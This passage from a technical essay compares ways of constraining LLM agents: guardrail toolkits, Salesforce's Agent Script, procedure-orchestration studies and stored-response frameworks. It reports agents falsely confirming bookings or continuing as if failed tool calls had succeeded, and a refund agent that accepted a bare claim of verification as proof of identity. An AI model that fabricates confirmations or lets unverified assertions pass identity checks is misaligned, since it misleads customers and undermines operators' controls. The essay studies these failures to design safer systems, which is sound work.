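The calls must run in sequence, and Rebedea and colleagues put the cost and delay at about three times those of an ordinary reply.

When a flow matches, it determines the next step. The model still writes the sentence, unless the developer has stored one, and it receives the step only as another line of text in its prompt. A step such as "inform cannot answer" makes a refusal very likely, but the model can refuse and then add an opinion. When no flow matches, the model chooses both the step and the wording.

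The toolkit can therefore respond to requests nobody planned for, but its guarantee is much narrower than Rasa's. Rebedea and colleagues describe the toolkit as a complement to the model's safety training and advise developers to avoid using it alone whenever possible.

### Agent Script: marking where the program calls the model

An Agent Script file contains logic instructions, which run as code, and prompt instructions, which are text for the model. A compiler turns the file into a graph whose nodes and transitions stay fixed during the conversation. According to Salesforce's 2026 guide for software architects, the engine calls the model when it reaches a node with prompt instructions. Nodes without them run as ordinary code, for example to fetch a record or compare an amount with a limit.

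At a node with prompt instructions, the program works through them from top to bottom, leaves out the branches whose conditions fail and assembles the rest into a prompt. Salesforce's *Agent Script Flow of Control* specifies that the model starts only when that prompt is complete. The model receives the prompt and a list of actions, and either picks an action or writes a reply. If the model picks an action, the program runs it, updates the stored values and builds a new prompt and action list, and this repeats until the model writes a reply.

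For the clinic, an action could look like this in simplified notation:

```
action book_appointment
    available when patient_verified and slot_free and booking_number is empty
    with patient_id = stored value
    with reason = ...
    then set booking_number from the result
```

If any of the three conditions fails, the action is missing from the list, and the model cannot choose it however the patient phrases her request. In Shi and colleagues' booking assistant, by contrast, the model could propose a forbidden step and the program rejected it afterwards. The patient's ID comes from a stored value, so the model cannot book for someone else by mistake. The three dots stand for the reason for the visit, which the model fills in from the conversation. A developer can test the conditions without running a model, because the list of actions depends only on the stored values.

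However, the conditions restrict the booking action but not what the model writes about it. The model can write "You're booked for Thursday" while the booking number is still empty, because a reply is always one of its options. Salesforce's engine can check whether a reply agrees with the retrieved data, but that check is another model call. Agent Script also has a block for rules that run after the model has finished, which Salesforce recommends as a guardrail layer. But the engine skips this block whenever the model chooses to show the user an action's output that the developer has marked as displayable. Salesforce documents this as known behaviour and advises developers to move any logic that must run to the start of the next part of the script.

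Salesforce gives three versions of an assistant that handles returned goods to show how much control a developer can hand over to the model. In the strictest version, the conditions force the main actions into a fixed sequence: verify the customer, find the order, issue the return. The model only fills in values and phrases the messages. In the loosest version, the model chooses the actions, their timing and nearly all their inputs, subject to only two rules. It cannot look up an order before the customer is verified, and it cannot issue a return before the program has found the order eligible.

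The middle version, which Salesforce describes as typical of agents in production, has a condition that is too weak. It makes the return available whenever the order is eligible, and the order remains eligible after the return has gone through. Unless the underlying returns program refuses duplicates, the model could issue the same return twice. The architects' guide warns about such loops and recommends a condition that becomes false once the action has run. The strict version does this by also requiring that no return number exists yet.

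### A valid command can still be the wrong command

In all three designs, the model still has to interpret what the user wants. A customer who tells Rasa's bank assistant that she has lost her wallet might want to freeze her card or cancel it. If the model issues the command to cancel the card when she wanted to freeze it, the program accepts the command, goes through the cancellation steps in the right order and correctly reports that the card no longer works. Neither the model nor the program has fabricated anything, but the customer can no longer use a card that she might have found an hour later.

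Values can be wrong in the same way. `SetSlot(amount, 1100)` is as valid as `SetSlot(amount, 110)`, and both pass a check that the amount is a number. The confirmation question protects the customer, because the program fills in the amount from the slot and they can see the mistake before the money moves. Rasa's sample flow requires the program to ask this question even if the confirmation slot is already filled, so the model cannot take an earlier remark as a yes. The command that asks the customer which task they mean also helps, but only if the model notices that the message is ambiguous.

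Rebedea and colleagues measured how often NeMo Guardrails assigns the right label to a user's message, using 231 messages to a bank that covered 77 kinds of request. The best model, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, was right 77% of the time when the label had to match exactly and 82% when a close paraphrase counted. The figures for gpt-3.5-turbo were 38% and 73%, since it tended to reword the labels. With only one stored example per label instead of all of them, text-davinci-003's exact-match accuracy fell from 77% to 50%. Both models are several years old and current ones very likely do better, but a wrong label can still lead the program to follow the wrong flow, even if it executes that flow correctly.

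Salesforce's *Get Started with Agent Script* explains that a developer can either fix a transition in code or offer it to the model as a tool. If the model chooses the transition, it can pick the wrong branch of the graph and, for example, send a customer who asks about shipping to the refund branch. The engine also normally uses a model to decide which branch a new request belongs to, although it can skip the full call when the answer is obvious.

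A gate can also pass the wrong person, because it tests only what its designer wrote. In Salesforce's returns example, the customer counts as verified if the program finds a customer record for the email address, so anyone who knows another customer's address would apparently pass. A sample in Salesforce's *Agent Script Reference* is safer, because the user has to provide a verification code that the program sends to the address. The architects' guide adds that the model should never set the variable that a gate tests, since the gate would then have the same weakness as Kelley's password gate.

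### Why Salesforce moved decisions out of the model

Salesforce adopted this design after trying one in which the model decided almost everything. In the earlier version of Agentforce, the model chose a topic, chose an action, and then wrote the reply, so even a simple request took at least three model calls. According to the architects' guide, the agent had no record of which steps a customer had completed and sometimes returned to finished ones.

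In *Building Enterprise AI Agents That Are Both Autonomous and Reliable* (2026), Phil Mui, who heads Agentforce engineering, recalls a test of a refund agent in early 2025. An engineer typed "my very valid and very verified email", and the agent accepted this as proof of identity and prepared to issue the refund. The model had interpreted the sentence plausibly, but no program checked whether it was true. Mui points out that nobody had used a clever attack. In the new design, a verification function must return success before the refund step becomes available.

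Distracting questions caused a different problem, which Salesforce calls drift. *Agentforce's Agent Graph* (Mui, 2025) gives the example of a home builder's agent helping a customer fill in an inquiry form. When the customer asks about the weather in Austin, the agent loses track of the form. If the graph stores the current step, the agent can answer the question and then return to the form.

The agents also dropped instructions. According to Longport's summary of reporting by The Information, Agentforce's chief technology officer, Muralidhar Krishnaprasad, said that models start to omit instructions when given more than eight. The home-security company Vivint, which used Agentforce for 2.5 million customers, had told it to send a satisfaction survey after every conversation, but sometimes it didn't. Vivint and Salesforce fixed this with a deterministic trigger, which was probably the right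 tool because sending the same survey every time requires no judgement.

Salesforce's *Doomprompting Won’t Get You Predictable AI Agents* says that agents follow strict prompt instructions 95% of the time and calls the remaining 5% unacceptable for tasks like order returns. According to heise's *Salesforce Gets Serious About AI Agents* (2026), Salesforce's Gary Lerhaupt similarly estimates that designs relying on the model alone are around 95% reliable, while business systems need 99.5% or more. Neither source gives a method for these figures. If they apply to single instructions and failures are independent, a procedure with eight instructions would run correctly 0.95⁸, or about 66%, of the time. At 99.5% per instruction, it would run correctly about 96% of the time.

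Salesforce presented Agent Script at its Dreamforce conference in October 2025. Winkelmeyer (2025) announced that the language was in pilot and would reach all customers as a public beta in November. General release followed in February 2026. Executives at the conference spoke mostly about predictability. In Tech Brew's *How Salesforce is trying to get companies to trust agents* (2025), vice-president Nancy Xu describes customers whose agents, built directly on a large lab's model, could hold a sensible conversation but were no use at scale if they did not first verify the user's identity. Sabastian Niles, the chief legal officer, said that eliminating hallucination might also eliminate creativity, and that combining fixed and free steps should reduce hallucination.

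In December 2025, The Information reported that Salesforce executives were telling customers that Agentforce sometimes works better when it relies less on language models. The Decoder's *Salesforce executives signal declining trust in large language models* summarises the report. Sanjna Parulekar, a senior vice-president of product marketing, said that people at the company had trusted the models more a year earlier, and cited the models' randomness and tendency to ignore instructions. Many commentators took this as a retreat from language models. Keenan (2026) writes in *What the “Salesforce Capitulated on LLMs” crowd reveals about the chatbot fallacy* that some analysts called "deterministic" a euphemism for less AI.

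A Salesforce spokesperson denied any retreat and said the company was being more intentional about where it used the models. Madhav Thattai, chief operating officer of Salesforce AI, says in Morgan, *Is Salesforce Losing Confidence in LLMs?* (2026), that the company had held from the start that a model alone was not sufficient, and that models remained essential for conversation and flexible reasoning. He adds that their reasoning became less consistent as processes grew more complex, and that in finance or healthcare "90% consistency is not okay". Keenan defends the company more forcefully and compares the model to a power plant that needs a grid, but grants that customers were right to question vendors who had promised autonomy without guardrails.

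The critics and the company are describing the same change. Salesforce took decisions about order and permission away from the model because the model had made them unreliably. It still uses the model to read messages and write most replies, and it has not scaled back its plans for agents. Rijo (2026), in *Salesforce agents gain a runtime that pursues goals over weeks, not chats*, reports a September launch of seven ready-made agents for sales, service, commerce and office work. The company's case lacks a comparison of error rates before and after the change. Its published accounts contain descriptions of individual failures, rounded percentages and assurances that the new design works.

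Salesforce also expects to loosen the scripts eventually. In *The “Intern” in the Machine*, published by Salesforce in February 2026, Joe Inzerillo concedes that scripting may sound like a step backward and compares today's agents to interns, who start with a script and earn more freedom as they prove reliable. He also describes an internal service agent that had begun recommending competitors' software to Salesforce customers. The company responded with a strict ban on mentioning any other company's product, which made the agent useless to customers who wanted to connect Salesforce to tools they already owned. Salesforce then replaced the ban with an instruction to act in the customer's best interest while remaining a Salesforce employee, so the model again decides when to mention other products.

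## Outside control of the steps compared with a procedure in the prompt

Salesforce stopped letting the model decide the order of steps but published no error rates from before and after the change. In 2026, two research groups compared control by an outside program with a procedure in the prompt and reached opposite conclusions. At Sword Health, a digital health company that treats pain, a program that gave the model one step at a time outperformed a prompt containing the whole procedure. Two months later, a group from i14 and the University of Melbourne found that the prompt did better. Both groups tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the choice of model cannot explain the conflict.

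### Arbor: one step at a time

In *Arbor*, Silva, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) describe Sword Health's triage system, which asks questions to establish what kind of care a patient needs. The questions form a decision tree with 449 nodes and 980 transitions. The full tree takes about 120,000 tokens to write out, roughly the length of a novel.

Arbor stores the tree as a list of transitions. Each entry holds a starting node, a question, the answer that triggers the move and the node it leads to. Before the program accepts a tree, it checks that every node is reachable, that every transition leads to a real node and that no loop lacks an exit. A database holds the patient's current node, and each new message starts the following procedure:

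1. The program fetches the transitions out of the current node, of which there are about two on average.
2. A model call picks one of them, or answers "stay" if the patient has not yet given enough information.
3. If the model picked a transition, the program moves to the new node and starts again from step 1. This lets it pass over questions the patient has already answered.
4. When the model answers "stay", or the node has no exits, a separate model call writes the message. Its prompt contains the node's question, the conversation and the reasoning from the previous call.

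The model can therefore take the wrong exit, but it cannot jump to an unrelated part of the tree.

For comparison, the team put the whole tree into one prompt and had a single model call work out the current node, choose the next one and write the message. They tested both designs on 20 recorded conversations between clinicians and patients. They had marked the correct node before and after each of the 174 patient turns, and a design scored a point for each turn it ended on the marked node. The team ran every turn five times on ten models, counting GPT-5 as three because they used it at three levels of reasoning.

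| Model | Whole tree in the prompt | Arbor |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B | 14.9% | 66.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43.3% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 51.7% | 90.7% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 62.8% | 92.1% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 82.8% | 90.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.9% | 90.9% |
| Mean of all ten | 58.8% | 88.2% |

Arbor also cut the average cost per turn from 16.6 cents to 1.2 cents, because it did not have to send the whole tree each time. The average wait fell from 34 seconds to 15, although Claude Sonnet 4.5 took about twice as long with Arbor as without it.

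The gain depends heavily on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained 48 points, while Gemini 3 Flash gained only 7. Some of the gain may also come from extra information in the prompt rather than from the step-by-step design. According to the published prompts, Arbor gives the model the patient's current node, while the single prompt requires the model to work it out from the chat. A developer could add the current node to the single prompt with one line of code, but the study does not test the effect of doing so.

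Silva and colleagues also checked whether splitting the work made the messages worse. Three physical therapists judged messages by GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, in 50 cases where both designs had reached the right node. They accepted 97.3% of Arbor's messages and 100% of those from the design with the procedure in the prompt, a difference of about four in 150 judgements. In a post also titled *Arbor* on the company's website, Silva calls this difference too small to resolve with 50 cases. The grounds for rejection included made-up facts about the patient or the procedure, so this part of the study comes closest to measuring fabrication. The therapists rated the accepted messages from both designs about equally natural.

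### What 88% per turn means for a whole conversation

The 20 conversations average 8.7 patient turns. If errors are independent, as assumed in the estimate for Salesforce's eight instructions, Arbor at its mean accuracy of 88.2% would complete about 34% of conversations without a wrong step (0.882^8.7). With Claude Sonnet 4.5, Arbor would complete about 44% without one. To reach 95%, a system would need to be right on about 99.4% of turns.

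The real share of error-free conversations is probably higher than 34%, because errors tend to cluster in confusing conversations. Some errors are also harmless. A clarifying question is scored as wrong whenever the marked path goes on to the next step, although in triage it may be safer to ask again.

But Arbor has no built-in way to go back, so unless the tree contains a return path, an early mistake leaves the patient on the wrong branch for the rest of the conversation. The test could not measure this, because each turn came from a recorded conversation that a clinician had kept on course.

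### Dennis and colleagues: the whole procedure in the prompt

Dennis, Diamond and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Prompting Obsoletes Agent Orchestration for Procedural Tasks*, compared a prompt containing the whole procedure with an orchestrator, a program that tracks the current step and adds that step's instructions to the prompt. They built the orchestrator with LangGraph, a widely used framework for agents. Where the procedure branches, the orchestrator makes an extra model call to choose the branch.

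Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the agent in both designs, and another copy of Claude played the customer. The team ran 200 conversations per design for each of three procedures: booking a trip, fixing a problem with Zoom and settling an insurance claim. Claude rated each conversation from 1 to 5 on five criteria without being told which design had produced it. A conversation failed if it scored 3 or less for task success, meaning that the agent did not bring the procedure to a proper end.

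| | Travel | Zoom support | Insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps in the procedure | 14 | 14 | 55 |
| Failures with the orchestrator | 24% | 9% | 17% |
| Failures with the procedure in the prompt | 11.5% | 0.5% | 5% |
| Cost per conversation with the orchestrator | $0.077 | $0.054 | $0.174 |
| Cost per conversation with the procedure in the prompt | $0.103 | $0.076 | $0.223 |

The orchestrator was cheaper because its prompts were shorter, even though it made 1.2 to 1.7 times as many model calls.

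Claude may favour text it wrote freely, so the team had GPT-4.1 rescore all 1,200 conversations. GPT-4.1 also rated the prompt design higher on task success, accuracy and consistency for all three procedures. Of 15 comparisons, 11 significantly favoured the prompt and none favoured the orchestrator. The large gap in naturalness almost disappeared, which suggests that Claude was biased towards text it wrote freely. The rescoring gives only average scores, so the failure rates in the table depend on Claude's judgement alone.

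The accuracy criterion covers only whether the agent correctly used what the customer had said, so an agent could invent a hotel and still get full marks. The agents also had no tools, so when the travel agent confirmed a trip, there was no system to book it. For a clinic, a false confirmation like this would be the worst error, but in this test it counted as completing the procedure. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that orchestration may still help when an agent has to work with outside systems.

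### Training the procedure into the model

The same group also tried training the procedure into the model instead of putting it in a program or the prompt. In *Compiling Agentic Workflows into LLM Weights*, Dennis, Patil and colleagues (2026) had Claude write thousands of sample conversations that followed different paths through each procedure, then trained small open models on them. The finished agent receives only a short prompt, such as "You are a helpful travel booking assistant", and follows the procedure it learned in training.

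The small models failed in 5.5% of travel, 11% of Zoom and 9% of insurance conversations. They did better than the LangGraph orchestrator on travel and insurance, but worse than Claude with the procedure in its prompt on Zoom and insurance. Claude with the full prompt cost 128 to 462 times as much per conversation. Changing the procedure requires retraining the small models, which takes 30 to 50 minutes on eight high-end processors or three to four hours on one.

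Dennis and colleagues say that this design has no routing failures "by construction", but that is true only in the sense that it has no separate router. The model can still choose the wrong next step, and no gate can stop it because no program stores the current step.

The scores can also miss false statements. In one of the published sample conversations, a customer wants to see a festival in Japan, and the trained model recommends Kyoto's Gion Festival "in late May/early June". The festival takes place in July, but the judge gave the conversation 5 out of 5 for both task success and naturalness.

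### Why the two experiments disagree

The most obvious difference between the studies is the size of the procedures, about 120,000 tokens for the triage tree and about 4,000 for the insurance procedure. Models often overlook material in the middle of a very long prompt, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 seems to have done so with the triage tree. Size explains why the prompt design did well in one study and badly in the other, but not why the orchestrator did worse than the prompt on short procedures, where one would expect the two to be about equal.

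The design of the orchestrator is a better explanation for the high failure rate under LangGraph. In the training study, the group ran a small untrained model, Qwen 2.5 3B, under a different orchestrator of their own. This system failed in only 4.5% of travel conversations, compared with 24% for the far larger Claude under LangGraph and 11.5% for Claude with the whole procedure in its prompt. Its average task success score was slightly lower than the LangGraph system's, so it was not better overall. Dennis and colleagues argue that any system which gives the model one step at a time and uses model calls to choose branches will have similar failures. This result and Arbor's both count against that claim.

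The published instructions may explain why the orchestrated agent sometimes looped between steps in the travel procedure. The first branching point tells the model to ask for any missing details, and the procedure then sends the conversation to a separate step for missing details. Arbor avoids this loop because it chooses a step before it writes anything and can move past several answered questions in one turn.

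The two studies also measured different things. Arbor's score checks every step against a marked path. In the other study, the judge's instructions describe good and bad conversations but do not include the procedure, so an agent that skipped a required question could still score well if the conversation ended tidily. The judge could miss such errors in either design, and this would favour the prompt only if the model skipped more steps without outside control.

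Simulated customers add some noise. In the published Zoom example, both agents suggest checking the computer's microphone permissions. One simulated customer finds the permission switched off, turns it on and is happy. The other replies that the browser already has permission, and the conversation drags on without a solution. Dennis and colleagues blame the orchestrator for never finding the cause, but its simulated customer had ruled that cause out. Such chance differences should roughly even out over 200 conversations, so they cast more doubt on the explanation than on the failure rates.

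Both groups also had an interest in the outcome. Everyone on the Arbor paper works for Sword Health, which uses a triage system of this kind with patients. Four of the five people on the opposing paper list i14 as their affiliation, and their second paper promotes an alternative to orchestration. Neither group shows signs of bad faith, but each had more reason to refine the design that won. The losing designs were the Arbor study's single prompt, which lacked the current node, and the opposing paper's LangGraph orchestrator, which had trouble with a 14-step procedure.

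Differences in the procedure's length and the orchestrator's quality probably explain most of the conflict. If so, a short procedure that needs no outside systems can go in the prompt, and the word "obsoletes" in the title is too strong.

### Tests with tools, failures and later models

Other 2026 studies gave the agents tools. *Beyond IVR* (Balaji, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) compared a prompt containing the whole procedure with a state machine on 703 simulated customer-service conversations. In the state machine, code reads the result of each tool call and decides the next step without using a model. A conversation scored zero if the agent missed, added or misplaced a single tool call. Otherwise, its score was the share of values the agent filled in correctly.

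GPT-4o averaged 0.564 with the whole procedure in the prompt and 0.717 with the state machine. When every tool worked and the customer supplied all the information, the two designs tied at 0.87. When a tool failed, the prompt design fell to 0.511, while the state machine stayed at 0.857. Agents using the prompt design often carried on as if the failed step had succeeded. A clinic's assistant, for example, might announce a booking that does not exist. The test by Dennis and colleagues had no tools that could fail, so it resembles the condition in which the two designs tied.

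The model still made up values with the state machine, though less often than with the procedure in the prompt. In one case a customer's credit score was 720, but the agent submitted 700, an example figure from the tool's description. Balaji and colleagues work for Observe.AI, which runs state machines of this kind for its clients. They tested only older models.

Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *PolicyGuide*, used GPT 5.4 and came close to separating the possible causes. They turned a company's written policy into a graph. Each time the customer wrote, a second copy of the model compared the conversation with the graph and told the agent about the first step it had not yet completed. Ordinary code stored the position in the graph between turns. The team then removed parts of the system and ran 40 telecom support tasks, counting a task as solved only if the agent succeeded in all four attempts:

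- Without the graph or the checker, the agent solved 25% of tasks.
- With the graph in its own prompt, it solved 32.5%.
- With a checker that had the policy as plain text, it solved 35%.
- With a checker that had the graph and the stored position, it solved 67.5%.

This gain came from having something outside the agent keep track of its place in the graph. The extra model call cannot account for it, because the checker with the plain policy used the same calls and helped much less. The graph alone was not enough either, since putting it in the agent's own prompt lowered the share of retail tasks solved from 57.5% to 35%.

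The checker's prompt contained the whole graph, whereas Arbor's model gets only the exits from the current node. Dennis and colleagues say orchestration leaves the model without an overview, but PolicyGuide shows that a system can track the steps from outside and keep the overview. The approach costs about 40 cents per conversation. Its control is also looser than a gate's, because the program blocks the first unauthorised change to a customer's account but lets further attempts through until the customer writes again.

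Kang and colleagues also checked whether the agent had followed the procedure when it reached the right result. Among telecom conversations that ended correctly, only 35% included every required step in the right order without guidance, compared with 63% with PolicyGuide. A judge who looks mainly at how a conversation ends can therefore miss many skipped steps.

The gains were smaller where the order of steps mattered less. On airline tasks, where few rules concern order, Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 72% to 78%. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) adds that a stronger model may need less control. It compares four ways of using a record of the task's progress:

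- leaving the model to rely on the transcript
- showing it a checklist
- giving it an instruction on each turn
- blocking actions that do not fit the current state

Stronger control generally worked better. For the two open models, a checklist was not enough even for small procedures. A frontier model could use a checklist well if it reasoned before each turn, and blocking was then no longer significantly better than instructions. Blocking lowered the score on one of two outside benchmarks.

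### Should a model ever choose the next step?

Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reject the comparison in *LLM-as-Code*, arguing that control decisions should not be left to a model, however much models improve. Their example is an agent that has to fetch eight web pages, summarise each one and write a report. An agent that decides what to do next may fetch one page twice, skip another or stop early, whereas a loop in ordinary code visits all eight pages every time.

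The argument uses the same arithmetic as the calculation for Arbor. A better model makes fewer errors per decision but still makes some, so a long enough task will go wrong. The conclusion is that a program should handle every loop, branch and sequence, and call the model only for work that needs judgement, such as writing a summary.

This is clearly right for the eight web pages, because the correct next step depends only on which pages the program has already fetched. But in much of triage, the next step depends on what the patient means. For example, ordinary code can't reliably interpret "a funny feeling down my leg" to decide whether to ask about nerve damage next. Qi and colleagues allow for such cases by letting the program query the model for the next stage and branch on its answer. The model is then making the control decision, as it does in Arbor, which still went wrong on about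 12% of turns.

They also report a result on OSWorld, a test in which agents operate ordinary computer programs. Their agent, built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, completed 86.8% of tasks within 15 steps. The public leaderboard lists Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 72.1% with up to 100 steps. The difference is large, but the agents may differ in much more than what controls the loop. They concede that exploratory work with no known structure may go better with the model in charge.

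Writing all the control flow by hand takes a lot of work. In *AgentOrch*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could instead write the program once and leave it to run. They ran the test in October on 650 business procedures with 64 tools. In one condition, the model wrote a complete workflow in advance, and a program ran it without calling the model again. In the other, the model chose each tool call after receiving the result of the previous one.

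For every model, choosing step by step was more accurate than using a workflow written in advance. The gap was 40.7 percentage points for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 15.1 for GPT-5.6 Sol Thinking and 8.5 for Claude Opus 5 Thinking, which scored about 60% with the workflow and 68% step by step. In a comparison of usage on three models, the step-by-step method needed about 23 times as many model calls.

Many of the workflows written in advance failed, often because the model chose suitable tools but gave them the wrong kind of input, or referred to a result that an earlier step would not produce. Letting the model revise its workflow after trial runs improved accuracy by about 6 points on average. Liu and colleagues also had three models revise their workflows using only the error messages from a check before the first run, which achieved about three quarters of the gain. Training on 3,000 other workflows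 added about 12 points.

These results are not evidence against a procedure that people have written and checked, as in Arbor. In AgentOrch, the model had to work out the order of the steps itself, because the task descriptions listed the requirements out of order by design. A workflow written by a model needs the same checking, because the program will repeat any mistake in it on every run.

### An experiment that could settle the question

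Arbor changes three things at once. The program keeps track of the current step, the model receives only the exits from that step, and separate calls choose the step and write the message. A better experiment would vary these one at a time. The program has to know the current step before it can fetch the exits, which leaves three arrangements to test:

- the whole procedure in the prompt, with the model keeping track of the step
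- the whole procedure in the prompt, with the program supplying the current step
- only the exits from the current step in the prompt, with the program keeping track

Each arrangement would run once with a single model call per turn and once with separate calls, making six designs. The unchanged LangGraph orchestrator would be the seventh. All seven would use the same recent model and the same procedure, cut down to about 15, 50, 150 and 450 nodes. They would connect to a working booking system in which some requests are deliberately made to fail.

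If prompt length is the cause, both arrangements that include the whole procedure should do well at 15 nodes and fall behind at 450. If models mainly lose track of the current step, supplying it should close most of the gap even at 450 nodes. If the LangGraph orchestrator was a poor one, Arbor's design should beat it on the 14-step travel procedure and do at least as well as putting the procedure in the prompt.

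To test whether the scoring method affects the results, the researchers would score the same conversations both against marked steps and with a judge who does not know which design produced them. They would use recorded turns as well as live conversations, in which an early mistake can affect everything after it. Sword Health and i14 could each tune their preferred design beforehand, and a group with no stake in either would run the test. That group should also check every message against the booking system's records and count how often each design produces a message telling a patient about an appointment that does not exist, which none of these studies has done.

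## Answering only with stored, approved text

Even when a program controls every step, a model often writes the message, which can be false. Developers can instead have people write or check every sentence in advance. Some of these sentences are templates with gaps that the program fills in, such as "Your appointment is at [time]". Rasa's bank assistant mostly works this way, with each template tied to a fixed step of a flow. Other systems use a classifier or a language model to pick the stored sentence that best fits the conversation.

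### Chatbots in sensitive fields

Before large language models became common, most chatbots for health counselling used stored sentences. *Hints of Independence in a Pre-scripted World* (Başar, Hendrickx and colleagues, 2022) describes two kinds. In a rule-based chatbot, people script every exchange. A retrieval-based chatbot searches a collection of sentences for the one most relevant to the conversation. Designers trusted both because humans had written the sentences, which, according to Başar and colleagues, almost eliminates the risk of false or offensive statements. Their examples include chatbots that help people stop smoking, answer questions about HIV and support people's mental health.

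The stored sentences take a lot of work to write, and users soon see the same ones again. Başar and colleagues warn that people who are supposed to return for several counselling sessions stop after the first. The HIV chatbot skipped its best match at random to avoid repetition, so users sometimes got a less suitable answer.

A company with records of its customer chats can build a store with less writing. *A comprehensive solution to retrieval-based chatbot construction* (2021) takes the sentences human agents used most often, groups similar ones and keeps one from each group, and staff then refine the wording. The paper then trains one model to match responses to conversations. It also has to teach the system when to suggest nothing, because otherwise the system would respond to every question, including those for which it has no stored answer.

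### How many answers a store needs

*How Many Utterances Are Needed to Support Time-Offset Interaction?* (Artstein, Leuski and colleagues, 2015) describes a University of Southern California project that measured how large a store has to be. The project recorded Pinchas Gutter, a Holocaust survivor, answering questions about his life, so that future museum visitors could get recorded answers to their own questions. The system can only replay what Gutter said, so it cannot invent testimony, which would be unacceptable.

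Experts had listed the 99 most important questions, but these made up only about 29% of what visitors said in an early test. The first recording session produced about 1,400 clips. Around 120 people then talked to the recordings while hidden operators chose the clips by hand, and the clips directly addressed at least 58% of their questions. The team used the unanswered questions to plan a second session, which added about 600 clips and raised coverage to 95% on new questions. Coverage is the share of requests for which the store holds a suitable response, whether or not a program would find it.

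In *Evaluating Spoken Dialogue Processing for Time-Offset Interaction* (2015), Traum, Georgila and colleagues replaced the operators with a speech recogniser and a classifier that scores how well each clip fits the question. If the best score is below a threshold, the system plays a clip in which Gutter asks the visitor to repeat the question. If the system keeps failing to find a good enough clip, Gutter says he doesn't know, then that he can't answer, then suggests another topic, and finally tells a story of his own. Raising the threshold reduces wrong answers but leaves more questions unanswered. Traum and colleagues consider a missing answer usually better than a wrong one.

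They tested the system on 400 questions that the stored clips could answer. It gave a suitable direct answer to 60–66% of them and a wrong one to 10–16%, and for the rest it mostly played an off-topic clip. Some of the clips last less than a second and contain only "yes" or "no". Gutter did say "yes", but if the system plays that clip after a different question, the visitor may hear a false statement. The same applies to any approved sentence, because people approve its wording without knowing every question it will follow.

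### How Parlant chooses a response

Parlant, a Python framework for customer-service agents, uses a large language model to make the choice. Parlant's *Canned Responses* sets out four stages:

1. The model drafts a reply in its own words, based on the conversation, the developer's instructions and any data from other programs.
2. The program retrieves the stored templates that are most similar to the draft.
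3. The program fills in the fields of these templates, for example with a time from the booking system.
4. The model compares the results with its draft and selects the best fit.

In the documentation's example, a shopper asks whether an item is in stock. The model drafts "Yes, we've got this item in stock!" and an offer of help, but the shopper receives the stored reply "Yep, we have it. Should I add it to your cart?"

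Searching with the draft has an advantage over searching with the shopper's question, because a question and its answer may share few words. If a template's wording still differs too much from the likely drafts, the developer can attach sample drafts to the template. The developer can also restrict a template to one situation or one step of a procedure, which leaves fewer wrong templates to choose from.

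What happens to the draft depends on the mode:

- **Strict:** The customer receives only stored responses. If none fits, the program sends a no-match reply, such as "Sorry, I can't help with that. Please call the clinic."
- **Composited:** The model rewrites its draft in the style of the retrieved templates.
- **Fluid:** The program sends a stored response if it finds a good match, and otherwise sends a message that the model has written.

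Only strict mode is meant to prevent the customer from seeing the model's own wording. Composited mode controls the style but not the facts, so a false booking confirmation would go out in the clinic's usual tone. Parlant's documentation describes this mode inconsistently. *Message Generation* describes it as a mixture of stored fragments and generated text, while the older *Utterance Templates* describes the model rewording a stored template. The model writes part of the message under all three descriptions.

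A developer can run a Parlant agent in fluid mode and switch to strict mode for payments or legal disclaimers. When several modes apply, Parlant uses the most restrictive one. But the switch works only if Parlant detects that the conversation has turned to payments.

### The clinic's booking confirmation

Parlant also has a rule that could prevent the false booking. If a template refers to a field that no program has supplied, the template is unavailable, however closely it resembles the draft. The clinic could store this confirmation:

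```
You're booked with {{doctor}} at {{time}}.
Your booking number is {{booking_number}}.
```

Suppose a patient asks "So am I booked?" while the request is still pending, and the model drafts "Yes, you're booked for Thursday at 10:30." The stored confirmation closely matches this draft, but the booking tool has not supplied a booking number, so the program removes the template from the candidates. The patient receives another stored sentence, perhaps that the clinic is still processing her request, or the no-match reply. Once the booking system confirms the appointment, the tool supplies all three values and the template becomes available. The program copies the appointment time into it, so the model can't write "Tuesday" instead of "Thursday".

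Parlant's website calls these safeguards "structural and deterministic". That is accurate for the rule itself, since the same missing field always removes the same template. Whether the rule prevents false statements depends on how the developer writes the tools and templates.

The tool must return a booking number only if the booking succeeds. The rule checks only whether the field exists, so a tool that returned "none" as the booking number after a failure would still make the confirmation available. Every other sentence that implies a booking also needs a field like this. "You're all set, see you then!" is always available because it has no fields, so the model could select it to match a false draft.

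Parlant's shopping example has this weakness. "Yep, we have it" contains no field from the stock database, so if the model wrongly drafts that a sold-out item is in stock, the program can send an approved sentence that makes the same false claim. Another sample template in the documentation, for announcing that a product is in stock, has the customer's name as its only field. That field is always available because Parlant uses "Guest" for anyone who has not registered. A shop could add a stock field to both templates and have its tool leave the field out when the item has sold out.

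### Does strict mode eliminate hallucination?

Parlant's documentation claims that restricting an agent to approved responses means "completely eliminating the risk of even subtle unwanted or hallucinated outputs". This is nearly right for newly invented sentences, but too strong for false statements in general. The same page later claims, more carefully, that developers can prevent misleading statements about data or state by coordinating responses and tools correctly.

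Even when every field is correct, the model can pick the wrong template. A patient who asks whether to fast before a cholesterol test might get the clinic's answer about thyroid tests, which correctly says that patients can eat as usual before those tests but is wrong as an answer to her question. In *Bad redirection towards responses that have nothing to do with the question* (2024), a post on Zendesk's support forum, a user describes telling a bot with stored responses "I lost my phone" and getting the reply for a network problem. The example phrases for that reply didn't mention phones or losing anything.

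The stored text may also be out of date, as may have happened with Air Canada's chatbot. The clinic could prevent this for opening hours by having the program copy them from its calendar, as long as staff keep the calendar up to date.

Parlant also has several features that allow generated text in its responses. The model fills in any field whose name begins with "generative". The documentation's example asks why the customer wants to return an item, and the model supplies the item's name. That is fairly harmless, but in "Please fast for {{generative.hours}} hours" the model would invent a medical instruction inside an approved sentence. The model also normally writes short acknowledgements such as "Let me look into that", unless the developer provides a list. A tool can also return a complete answer as a candidate response. If that tool uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model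 writes an answer from retrieved documents, nobody has approved the answer.

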